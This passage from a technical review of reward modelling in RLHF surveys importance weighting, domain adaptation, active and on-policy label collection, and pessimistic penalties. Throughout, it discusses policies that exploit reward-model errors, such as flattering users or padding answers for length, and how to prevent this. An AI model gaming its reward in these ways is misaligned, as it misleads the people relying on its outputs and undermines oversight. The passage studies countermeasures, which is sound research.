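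Three rounds also beat standard training when both were tried on larger models, though with only one seed each. The win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 64.9% to 79.8% for Pythia 6.9B. The gains were smaller on general chatbot requests, where Qwen improved from 66.1% to 69.5%. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries in place of the reward model, the win rate for Pythia 1B rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

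### How much the weights contribute

These are substantial improvements, but it is doubtful that the importance weights explain most of them. Exact weights for whole texts vary so much that a handful of pairs would dominate the training, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them. Writing $P_i$ and $P_1$ for a pair's probability under the current and starting policies, the weights in their language-model experiments were

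$$\left(\frac{P_i}{\alpha P_1 + (1 - \alpha) P_i}\right)^{\eta}, \qquad \alpha = 0.9,\quad \eta = 0.001$$

The power of 0.001 greatly reduces the differences between weights. A pair with a log-ratio of 50 is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as likely under the current policy as under the starting one, but raising that ratio to the power 0.001 gives $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05. The mixture in the denominator also caps the ratio at 10 before the power is applied, so no pair can have a weight above $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair with a log-ratio of −200 still gets a weight of about 0.82.

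With such weights, the retrained reward model minimises nearly the same loss as the original. In the example with answer lengths, flattening the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001 would leave the fitted amount at +0.98 instead of changing it to −0.98.

An ablation, in which the researchers switched on parts of the method separately, also suggests another explanation. They ran it on Pythia 1B with a single seed:

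| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference but keeping the original reward model gained 7.9 of the 9 points that separate PPO from two rounds of OCRM. The remaining 1.1 points are less than the typical variation between seeds. A third round gained another 3.1 points, which is also hard to interpret from one run. Changing the KL reference lets the policy move further from its starting point, but that doesn't fully explain the gain, since PPO with a weaker penalty improved without matching OCRM.

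Retraining the reward model could also help without any weighting. A policy trained against one reward model learns to exploit that model's errors, and experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a new training run may produce different ones. Retraining the reward model at each stage with all weights equal to 1 would separate this effect from that of the weights, but Ackermann and colleagues report no such run.

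They did vary the power. With two rounds and $\alpha = 1$, the win rates were 74.3% for a power of 0.001, 70.0% for 0.003, 74.3% for 0.01 and 72.2% for 0.03, against 64.4% for PPO. If the weights caused the gains, one might expect stronger weights to help, at least up to a point, but the win rates show no such trend.

The clearest support for the theory comes from a toy problem in which the policy chooses a point on a square. The experiment used the exact weights and a reward model too small to fit the true reward everywhere. Ordinary PPO improved and then got worse, while OCRM came close to the best policy in three rounds. So importance weighting can work as the theory predicts when the initial sample covers the space well. OCRM looks useful for training language models, but its success there seems to depend largely on something other than the weights.

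### Effective sample size

Flattening was a response to a general weakness of importance weights. When a few comparisons have very large weights, the result depends heavily on those few labels. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give an equally precise estimate. If all the weights are equal, it is the actual number of comparisons. If 990 comparisons in a dataset of 1,000 have a weight of 1 and the other 10 have a weight of 50, the weights add up to 1,490 and their squares to 25,990, so the effective sample size is 1,490² / 25,990, or about 85.

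Flattening trades this loss of precision against the size of the correction:

| Power | Weight of each rare pair | Rare pairs' share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 33.6% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 6.7% | 755 |
| 0.001 | 1.004 | 1.0% | 1,000 |

The last row keeps nearly all the precision because it makes almost no correction.

A theorem by Ackermann and colleagues describes the same cost. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no single loss exceeds $B$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the weighted estimate $\tilde{\theta}$ satisfies

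$$L_i(\tilde{\theta}) - L_i(\theta^*) \le 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_n + WB\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

$\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how flexible the reward model is, and it shrinks as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. The second term is proportional to $W/\sqrt{n}$, so keeping it constant when the largest weight $W$ doubles takes four times as many comparisons. The weight of a pair is a product of two ratios, so if some responses have become 20 times as likely, $W$ can be 400. The bound is an upper limit, and the actual error may be much smaller.

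### Behaviours with no comparisons to weight

The main limit of every method above is that it can only reweight comparisons already in the dataset. If no comparison shows a behaviour, there is nothing to reweight. Reweighting also can't separate features that always appear together, such as length and correctness in the earlier example, even if some of the pairs are counted 50 times.

Ackermann and colleagues note that importance weighting requires that the starting policy could give any response the current policy can. They argue that language models always meet this condition because they give every response a probability above zero. That is true, but the developer only has a sample of the starting policy's responses, which can leave out unlikely ones.

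Suppose a response has a probability of one in a billion under the starting policy and 10% under the current one, so its importance ratio is 100 million. A sample of 200,000 responses from the starting policy will include it about 0.02% of the time. In the other 99.98% of samples, the weighted estimate of how often the current policy gives this response is zero. When the response does appear, the estimate is 100,000,000 / 200,000 = 500, although a share can't be more than 1. The average over all possible samples is 0.0002 × 500 = 0.1, which matches the true 10%, so the method is unbiased, but a developer who collects one dataset will almost certainly get zero.

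The effective sample size does not reveal this. If the 10 rare pairs in the example above had never been sampled, the dataset would consist of 990 pairs with a weight of 1, and its effective sample size would rise from 85 to 990. A low value shows that the data are a poor match for the current policy, but a high value is not evidence that the data cover it.

### Adapting with unlabelled responses

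A developer can usually collect any number of new responses cheaply and pay only for the labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses such unlabelled responses to adapt a reward model to a kind of text that has no comparisons. Its method, DIAL, adds two outputs to a language model. One is an ordinary reward, trained on the labelled comparisons. The other is a critic, a small network trained to distinguish the labelled kind of text from the unlabelled kind.

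The critic $d$ gives each text a score and tries to make the average scores of the two kinds differ as much as possible, subject to a limit on how quickly the score can change between similar texts. The largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance:

$$W_1 = \max_{d}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}[d(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}[d(x, y)]\Big)$$

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the points in one collection must move to turn it into the other. The critic is trained to increase this difference, while the language model is trained to reduce it by adjusting its internal features. If the difference becomes small enough, the reward output receives similar features for both kinds of text, and what it learned from one should carry over to the other. Unlike an importance ratio, the Wasserstein distance is still informative when the two collections don't overlap.

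Wu and Choudhury give a limit on the error for the unlabelled kind of text. Let $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ be the average probability that the reward model gives to the wrong choice on labelled and unlabelled texts. If $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change between similar texts, then

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \frac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

DIAL is designed to reduce both terms on the right. But the limit is useful only if people would judge texts with similar features alike, and the method can't check this without labels. It could match good answers of the labelled kind with bad answers of the unlabelled kind. The critic would then detect no difference, and the reward model would rank every labelled pair correctly but the unlabelled pairs the wrong way round.

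This is a particular concern if the unlabelled responses come from a policy that has started to exploit its reward model. Suppose the policy's new responses differ from the old ones mainly because they flatter the user. To make the two sets look alike, the language model would have to discard the features that indicate flattery, so the reward model could no longer penalise flattery. Wu and Choudhury didn't test DIAL on a changing policy.

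They tested it on four other kinds of transfer, using Gemma 2B. The language and style tests used questions and answers from Reddit, translated from English into Korean, Thai and Chinese or rewritten in formal language. The safety test used only 10 labelled comparisons and a large unlabelled set from the same source. The last test went from short fragments of student arguments to full essays, and measured how well the reward model's ranking correlated with human scores.

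| Transfer | Trained on available labels only | DIAL | Trained on labels for the new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to three other languages | 62.1% | 66.1% | about 66% |
| Formal to informal posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | about 73% |
| 10 safety comparisons to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Argument fragments to essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

On the translated posts, DIAL did as well as a reward model trained on labels in the new language. This is the method's most favourable case, since translating an answer changes its words but should hardly change whether people prefer it. On essays, DIAL closed only about a seventh of the performance gap between having no labelled essays and having them. Judging an essay involves qualities that a fragment doesn't have, such as the structure of the whole argument.

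## Collecting new comparisons where they are missing

Reweighting and adaptation both rely on labels that already exist. If no labeller has judged a long, wrong answer, the surest way to find out how people rate such answers is to collect new comparisons that include them. Labels are expensive, so the developer has to decide which comparisons to pay for.

### Stratifying, oversampling and following up

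Survey organisations often divide their frame into groups, called strata, and draw a set number of people from each. This lets them oversample a small group, which means including more of its members than a proportional sample would. A developer can do the same with behaviours, sorting prompts by topic and responses by length, tone or the model that wrote them.

Suppose 2% of candidate pairs include a refusal. A random sample of 1,000 pairs will contain about 20 of them, so an estimate of how often people prefer the refusal will have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If the developer reserves 200 of the 1,000 labels for pairs with a refusal, that standard error falls to 3.5 points. For the ordinary pairs, it rises only from 1.6 points to 1.8.

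The new dataset overrepresents refusals, which can bias overall figures. If labellers prefer the longer response in 60% of ordinary pairs and 10% of refusal pairs, the true average is 59%, but the raw average of the labels is 50%. Weighting ordinary pairs by 1.225 and refusal pairs by 0.1 corrects this. Collecting extra refusal pairs therefore improves estimates for refusals but reduces the effective sample size for the overall average by about a sixth, to about 832.

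A developer can sort responses only after generating them, but generation is cheap, so the developer can produce 200,000 responses, sort them with an automatic classifier and pay for labels on only a selection. If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 responses, about 200 will show it. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 2,180 responses, 180 of them correctly. Labellers would then have to read about 1,200 flagged responses to find 100 real examples, instead of about 100,000 random ones. The developer should also have some unflagged responses labelled, because otherwise labellers will never see the kinds of examples the classifier misses.

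The third survey method is following up nonrespondents. In the earlier example, labellers returned usable labels for only 30 of 100 rare pairs. The developer could pick 20 of the other 70 at random and give them to specialists who have more time. Suppose the original labellers preferred the blunter response in 80% of the 30 pairs, and the specialists prefer it in 40% of the 20. The estimate for all 100 pairs is then 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%, whereas reweighting the original labels would leave it at 80%. This works even if the labellers' opinions of the pairs affected which ones they skipped, as long as nearly all the selected pairs get a label and the specialists judge as the original labellers would have. None of the studies discussed below tests this method on preference data.

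### A second round of human labels

Even careful stratification can miss something. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and usually lost 1 for each move. The researchers listed nearly 30 million pairs of three-move clips, sorted them by how the two clips differed, and drew up to 20 pairs from each group.

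They then fitted rewards to the labels in two ways. The first assumed, as is usual, that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. A van trained on the resulting reward did worse than one that moved at random.

Both clips in every pair had the same number of moves, so any amount $c$ added to the reward for each move cancels out, and the comparisons can't show whether an extra move is good or bad. If the learned reward for a move is +1 instead of −1, the van earns the most reward by driving around forever without making the delivery.

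Knox and colleagues studied the failure with simulated labels to work out which comparisons might help, then collected a second round of labels from people. Some of the new pairs compared a clip that ended, at the destination or at a sheep, with one that didn't. The sampling rules for the first round had discarded all such pairs. Other new pairs compared a clip that ended early with one that ended later. If one van arrives on its first move and another on its third, adding $c$ to the reward for each move changes the difference between their total rewards by $2c$, so the labels now contain evidence about the penalty for moving.

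The second round supplied about a fifth of the final 1,812 labels, and it improved the policy learned under the usual assumption. But the other way of fitting the reward, which assumes that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving, had produced nearly optimal policies from the first round alone. That shortfall does change when the penalty for a move changes. How much a gap in the data matters can therefore depend on how people are assumed to choose.

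### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

Knox and colleagues had to work out for themselves what was missing. Active learning automates the choice by using the current reward model to decide which labels would be most informative. Liu and colleagues describe this as a problem in experimental design, in which each comparison should improve the estimated reward as much as possible for its cost. For a linear reward model, statisticians measure what the comparisons contribute with the Fisher information matrix:

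$$I = \sum_q p_q(1 - p_q)\, z_q z_q^\top$$

Here $z_q$ is the difference between the two responses' features in comparison $q$, and $p_q$ is the predicted chance that the first response wins. One common rule, D-optimal design, chooses comparisons that maximize the determinant of this matrix, because a larger determinant means a smaller range of plausible weights.

The rule works well on the length and correctness example. Suppose the dataset has $n_1$ pairs with a feature difference of (1, 1), in which the longer response is also more correct, and $n_2$ pairs with a difference of (1, −1), in which it is less correct. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the values of $p(1-p)$ for the two kinds, the determinant is

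$$4\, s_1 s_2\, n_1 n_2$$

If there are no pairs in which length and correctness conflict, the determinant is zero no matter how many pairs there are in which they agree. Adding a single conflicting pair makes it positive, so the rule picks the missing comparison. This works only if the reward model represents length and correctness separately and the candidates include a conflicting pair.

Simpler rules pick pairs where the reward model gives each response about a 50% chance of being preferred. But people may be evenly divided on such a pair, in which case another label adds little. Disagreement among several reward models is a better guide. If three models predict 10%, 50% and 90%, the data don't determine which response people prefer, whereas three predictions of 50% may reflect a real split. A rule based on disagreement would still never select pairs that all the models get wrong in the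 same way.

### Spreading comparisons out

Another approach is to cover the space of behaviours evenly, without using the reward model's predictions. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested an early version on simulated robots. The method measures the distance between candidates' features and chooses some candidates as centres, so that no candidate is far from its nearest centre. Finding the best set is hard, so a greedy rule adds one centre at a time, choosing the candidate furthest from its nearest centre.

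Suppose 97 candidates lie between 0 and 3 on a line and one lies at 10. Starting from a candidate at 0, the greedy rule chooses the one at 10 next. A random sample of three would include it about 3% of the time. The rule is good at finding unusual candidates, but distance doesn't measure whether people care about what makes them unusual. A response in an odd font and one with a dangerous instruction might be equally far from the rest.

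In the tests on a four-legged robot, spreading the comparisons out did no better than choosing them at random, and it was slower. Choosing by uncertainty did best. It also produced more ties when the simulated teachers could call two clips equally good, which supports the earlier point that ties can be informative. Because these teachers followed a known reward, the experiment doesn't show how people would handle pairs chosen for their difficulty.

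### Targeted labels against random ones

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test, in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, and the results were discouraging. They used DPO to train four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, collecting new comparisons from the current policy as it changed. With the same number of labels, they chose pairs either at random or by first selecting the prompts on which the policy was least certain and then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

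The rule did not consistently improve win rate, and it made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long. Its main benefit was stability. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness against one of the AI judges, random selection lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 because some runs collapsed. With the selection rule, accuracy hardly changed and the standard deviation was 0.4. The stronger models benefited much less.

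Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report much larger savings in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Their method matched or beat standard ways of building preference datasets with as little as one sixth of the labelled data. For each prompt, 30 models from 12 families generate candidate responses, and an ensemble of small reward networks gives each response a score and an uncertainty estimate. The method then chooses one pair to label and updates the networks after each batch.

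One of their best rules, DeltaUCB, picks the pair whose scores could differ most, given their uncertainty. Suppose response A scores 1.0 ± 0.1, B scores 0 ± 0.1 and C scores 0.2 ± 1.5. The largest possible gap between A and B is 1.2, but A could beat C by as much as 1.1 − (−1.3) = 2.4, so DeltaUCB sends A and C to the labeller. InfoMax, an older rule which selects only for the most uncertain outcome, would choose B and C. Both rules include C, the response with the most uncertain score, but DeltaUCB compares it with one that is probably good.

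The rule that Oh and colleagues tested also favoured large gaps, so that preference doesn't explain why the results differ. The pool of candidates is a more likely reason. Responses from 30 models vary far more than several responses from one policy, so there is a wider range to select from. The baselines also differed. Both studies used labels from AI judges.

Evidence from human labels is mixed as well. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a greedy uncertainty rule consistently beat existing methods on real preference datasets. But *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that on simulated control tasks labeled by crowdworkers, active selection did no better than random selection for any method. None of the methods predicted the crowdworkers' labels well, so this result may reflect the difficulty of the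 task more than the value of active selection.

Favouring large gaps also has a drawback. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) describes a trade-off between the margin in each comparison and how well the comparisons connect the responses to one another. If every pair sets an excellent response against a terrible one, few comparisons link the middling responses. The paper recommends concentrating labels on the comparisons that will matter where the reward model is used.

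These studies mostly measure average performance, which is a poor test of whether a method fills gaps. If a behaviour makes up 0.1% of the test prompts, raising accuracy on it from 50% to 90% raises the average by only 0.04 percentage points. Random selection may well be good enough for ordinary requests and still leave rare behaviours unlabelled.

### Fresh responses from the current policy

On-policy collection gathers comparisons of responses sampled from the current policy. If training against a faulty reward has raised some behaviour from 2% of responses to 40%, as in the earlier example, a fresh sample of 1,000 responses will contain about 400 examples of it instead of 20. A developer doesn't have to predict which responses the reward model will overrate, because training has already made them common.

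Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that fresh samples can also make each round of labels more useful than the last. They define coverage by how much the features vary. For a sampling policy $\pi$ and an ideal policy $\pi^*$, their coefficient is the smallest $C$ such that

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(v^\top \phi) \le C\, \mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(v^\top \phi)$$

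for every weighted combination $v$ of the features $\phi$. The variance is taken among responses to the same prompt and averaged over prompts. The ideal policy is the one that best trades the true reward against the KL penalty.

Suppose there is only one feature, whether a response asks a clarifying question. The ideal policy asks one half the time, so the feature's variance under that policy is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the starting policy asks one 1% of the time, the variance is 0.0099 and $C$ is about 25. If a first round of training raises the share to 20%, the variance rises to 0.16 and $C$ falls to about 1.6. Pairs in which only one response asks a question become much more common, so the next batch contains far more evidence about whether people like such questions.

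Kim and colleagues show that if each batch is large enough, the policy's distance from the ideal shrinks by a constant factor per round until random error in the labels sets a limit. To get within a distance $\varepsilon$, leaving out constants and some logarithms, the two approaches need roughly

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

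labels, where $R$ limits how far the ideal policy can be from the starting one and $C$ is the worst coverage within that range. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give 100,000 labels for offline training and about 3,900 for on-policy training. These numbers only illustrate how the two requirements grow, since the constants in the proof are large and the offline figure describes the worst case.

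The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that every label reflects the true preferences. It also assumes that adjusting weights on a fixed set of features can produce the ideal policy, that the ideal policy's responses vary in every feature, and that coverage changes fairly smoothly as the trained policy approaches the ideal one. The first batch still needs about $C$ labels. If the starting policy almost never gives some good response, $C$ is huge and the first round will probably provide no information about that response.

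To avoid this, Kim and colleagues propose drawing half the responses from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover every feature. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels no longer depends on $C$. But the developer needs to know the relevant features and be able to produce the responses the design requires. The main experiments don't test this version.

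They do test ordinary on-policy DPO, using Llama 3 8B to answer general chat prompts and another reward model to supply the labels. The comparison method made three passes through a fixed dataset, while the on-policy method collected a new batch in each of three rounds. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
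| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

On a summarisation task, offline DPO stopped improving after the first pass and then got worse, while on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds. In both tasks, each on-policy round also added new labels, so the experiments don't show how much of the benefit came from fresher responses and how much from more labels. Giving the offline method the same number of labels on the starting policy's responses would separate the two effects.

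Developers may not need to add much deliberate exploration to on-policy sampling. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that comparing the current policy's responses with the reference policy's is enough, with no bonus for uncertain responses. Their proof relies on the KL penalty, whose strength is $\tau$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps the best policy from making any response more than $e^{1/\tau}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. Their limit on the total loss during learning includes the same factor, which is about 22,000 at $\tau = 0.1$, so the guarantee is much more useful when the penalty is strong.

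### Searching for misjudged responses

On-policy sampling finds an overrated response only after the policy has started to give it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for the reward model's mistakes beforehand with a method called REFORM. A language model trained on the preference data writes a response that people would probably like, and the search steers its word choices towards a low score from the reward model. A second language model, trained on the same data with the labels reversed, writes bad responses, and the search steers its word choices towards a high score.

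The method keeps a good response if it scores below the rejected response in the original pair, and a bad one if it scores above the preferred response. It adds these to the dataset as new pairs with the order corrected, then trains a new reward model from scratch. Pathmanathan and Huang ran the search on only 5% of the training pairs. They chose those that the reward model already ranked most confidently, because earlier work found that such pairs strongly influence what it learns. Each pair can produce two new ones, and the training sets grew by about 10%.

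The search can produce kinds of responses that are missing from the original comparisons. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for help with a cyberattack on a bank, and both responses in the dataset complied. The search produced a refusal with some garbled spelling. The reward model scored it at −1.2, lower than the 2.1 it gave the rejected response, which described how to carry out the attack.

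The researchers tested robustness by making test responses wordier or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the REFORM models' accuracy less than that of ordinary reward models or of a rival method that enlarged the dataset eightfold, though capitalisation was an exception. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. With 512 test pairs per dataset, these differences could be due to chance.

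The old comparisons were needed to preserve accuracy on ordinary pairs. When the researchers trained the existing BeaverTails reward model further on the new examples alone, its accuracy on those pairs fell to 51.5%, close to chance. A developer who trains a reward model further on only a small set of failures could therefore make it less accurate on pairs it previously ranked correctly.

REFORM's labels are also assumptions. No person checked the responses assumed to be good, although Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 assessed a sample. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest sending the responses to human labellers, which seems wise because the search targets unusual text. They add that the method doesn't explain the failures it finds and can't find them all.

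### What the generator can't produce

All of these rules choose among responses that some model has written, so they can't pick a behaviour that never appears in those responses. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem in robots, where an untrained robot moves so aimlessly that a teacher has little worth comparing. PEBBLE, one of the methods they tested, therefore trains the robot to move in as many different ways as possible before asking for any labels.

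For language models, the developer can ask for deliberately different candidates, as Meta did for Community Alignment, or create responses with a particular combination of features. Nvidia used the second approach for a reward model described in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). Strong models usually write better answers, so a reward model might learn to recognise a strong model's style instead of a good answer. To prevent this, the team paired bad responses from a stronger model with good ones from a weaker model. One way to get a bad response was to give the stronger model a slightly different question, which produced a polished answer that didn't fit the original question. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend this kind of controlled collection in general, but it only helps with features somebody has thought to vary.

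Automatic selection also makes it harder to estimate averages. If a developer labels only the 1,000 most uncertain pairs out of 10,000, the other 9,000 had no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. Suppose the developer instead labels the 800 most uncertain pairs and 200 random ones from the remaining 9,200. Each random pair then represents 46 pairs and is weighted by 46. The effective sample size for the overall average is only about 236, but the estimate is unbiased, and the random pairs may reveal errors that the selection rule misses.

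Collecting new comparisons is also limited by what labellers can judge. Unfamiliar behaviour is often hard to judge, and rules that seek out close or uncertain pairs will send people more difficult cases. Knox and colleagues taught their participants the rules of a simple game and let them practise, but still discarded the data of 93 out of 143 people, 58 because they did poorly on a test of the rules and 35 because they preferred a clip in which the game's van hit a sheep. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose both the comparison and a labeller who is likely to know the answer. Few people may be able to spot a subtle error in a proof or a drug dose, and their time will cost much more than an ordinary labeller's.

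## Penalising behaviour the data do not cover

Sometimes a developer can't get new comparisons, because the budget has run out or nobody qualified is free to judge the responses. The option left is to lower the score of any response that the reward model has little basis to judge. Researchers call this pessimism, and its usual form is the lower confidence bound:

$$r_{\mathrm{LCB}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, u(x, y)$$

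Here $u$ is an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, such as the disagreement between several reward models, and $\lambda$ sets how much the uncertainty counts.

Suppose response A scores 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and response B scores 2.6 with an uncertainty of 1.0. The ordinary rule picks B. With $\lambda = 1$, A scores 1.8 and B scores 1.6, so the pessimistic rule picks A. The choice switches from B to A at $\lambda = 0.75$. B may still be the better response, but its high score is more likely to be a mistake.

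### What pessimism can guarantee

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out the theory for linear reward models. They consider every set of weights that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, and judge a policy by the least favourable of them. For a single response, this gives a lower confidence bound with

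$$u = \sqrt{(\phi - v)^\top (\Sigma + \kappa I)^{-1} (\phi - v)}$$

where $\phi$ is the response's features, $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the feature differences $z$ in the dataset, and $\kappa$ is a small positive number. The vector $v$ is the features of a reference response. It is needed because comparisons only determine gaps between rewards, so the uncertainty has to be about a gap too.

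In the length and correctness example, every pair differed by (1, 1). With the ordinary response as the reference and $\kappa = 0.01$, the uncertainty is about 1.0 for a long, correct response and 14.1 for a long, wrong one. A reward model that has learned to reward only length gives both a score of 2. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty corrects the ranking without new labels by lowering the long, correct response to 1.8 and the long, wrong one to −0.8, below the ordinary response's 0.

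Zhu and colleagues also construct a case with four possible responses in which picking the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best choice by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a pessimistic method of this kind can compete with the best policy that the data cover well, and that it never does much worse than the reference policy. The theory doesn't guarantee that the method will find the best behaviour if that behaviour is missing from the data.

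### Why a KL penalty is different

A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to the reference model, but it does so whether or not the reward is reliable. Suppose labellers have compared thousands of formal letters from other models. The reward model may score such letters accurately, but the KL penalty still discourages them if the reference model seldom writes formally. The penalty can also be too small where the reward is unreliable. If the reference model flatters the user in 20% of its responses and the comparisons contain no evidence about flattery, raising that share to 40% produces a divergence of only about 0.1. With $\tau = 0.1$, this reduces the policy's reward by about 0.01 points.

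A KL penalty does reduce the coverage that online training needs, as Song and colleagues showed, but Huang and colleagues prove that it is too weak to prevent overoptimisation in general. They replace it with a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the average probability ratio,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

instead of the average of its logarithm. In an earlier example, raising a group of responses from 2% to 40% and raising one response from 1 in 220,000 to 10% produced the same KL divergence. The average ratio is about 8 in the first case and 2,200 in the second, so a χ² penalty would treat the second as far more dangerous. It still measures distance from the reference model, though, so it would also discourage the formal letters.

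Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build pessimism into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, repeatedly draws 64 responses to a prompt, takes the one with the highest score, and trains the reward model to lower that score relative to the scores of the reference policy's responses. The reward model must also keep fitting the human comparisons, which prevents it from lowering every score. The researchers then used PPO to train a summarisation policy with a billion parameters, with and without a KL penalty. The table shows how often another AI model preferred the policy's summaries to human ones, and how far the policy had moved.

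| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, training failed badly with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. This is evidence that a policy can move far from its starting point without harm if the reward is reliable there. It is a weaker reason to switch methods, since the best pessimistic result beats the best ordinary one by only 0.6 points. The χ² method, which Xu and colleagues had to reimplement, did about as well as DPO on the summaries (39.2% against 38.8%).

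Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tried to identify directly which responses a reward model can score reliably. They added a second output to the reward model and trained it to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in the preference dataset's responses. A response counts as unsupported if it contains a token that this output rules out at that point. The reward model ranked pairs of supported responses correctly 75.9% of the time and pairs of unsupported responses only 58.1% of the time. A larger reward model, used in place of human judges, determined the correct rankings.

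During policy training, the method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported ones alone. With this method, the stand-in's score kept rising at KL divergences where policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty had already begun to get worse. However, tokens are a crude unit for this purpose, because a dangerous sentence can consist entirely of tokens that are common in the data.

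### How strong to make the penalty

There is no generally accepted way to choose $\lambda$. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules for combining $K$ reward models are versions of one formula:

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-r_k/\beta}\right) \approx \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores, and a smaller $\beta$ means more pessimism. The formula gives the average score when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is close to zero. The approximation on the right is exact if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution.

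The approximation can penalise a response far too heavily. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two at −1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact formula gives about −0.8, close to the lowest score. The approximation gives −6.6, although no model scored the response below −1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the rest of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five models. They suggest setting $\beta$ equal to the KL coefficient by default, but note that the two parameters control different things and needn't match.

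Developers can try several penalty weights. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) reports that PPO with a weight of 0 behaved much like training on an ordinary reward model, that a weight of 10 worked best, and that at 50 the policy stopped exploring and failed to learn a stable strategy. But choosing among weights requires a trusted measure of quality, which a developer without new labels may lack. Changing the weight also can't help with errors that all the reward models share.

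### Caution in best-of-n selection

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a penalty that needs only one reward model and no new labels. They applied it to best-of-$n$ selection, where a larger $n$ raises the chance of selecting an odd response that the reward model overrates.

Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a second network, the predictor, which they trained to reproduce the reward model's tenth-layer activations for a given prompt and response. The training data were Llama 3.2 3B's responses to the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The predictor's error should be low on similar responses and high on unusual ones, so its squared error serves as $u$. Reinforcement-learning researchers have long used such errors to reward an agent for exploring unfamiliar situations. Yu and colleagues subtract the error instead, and call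 the method caution.

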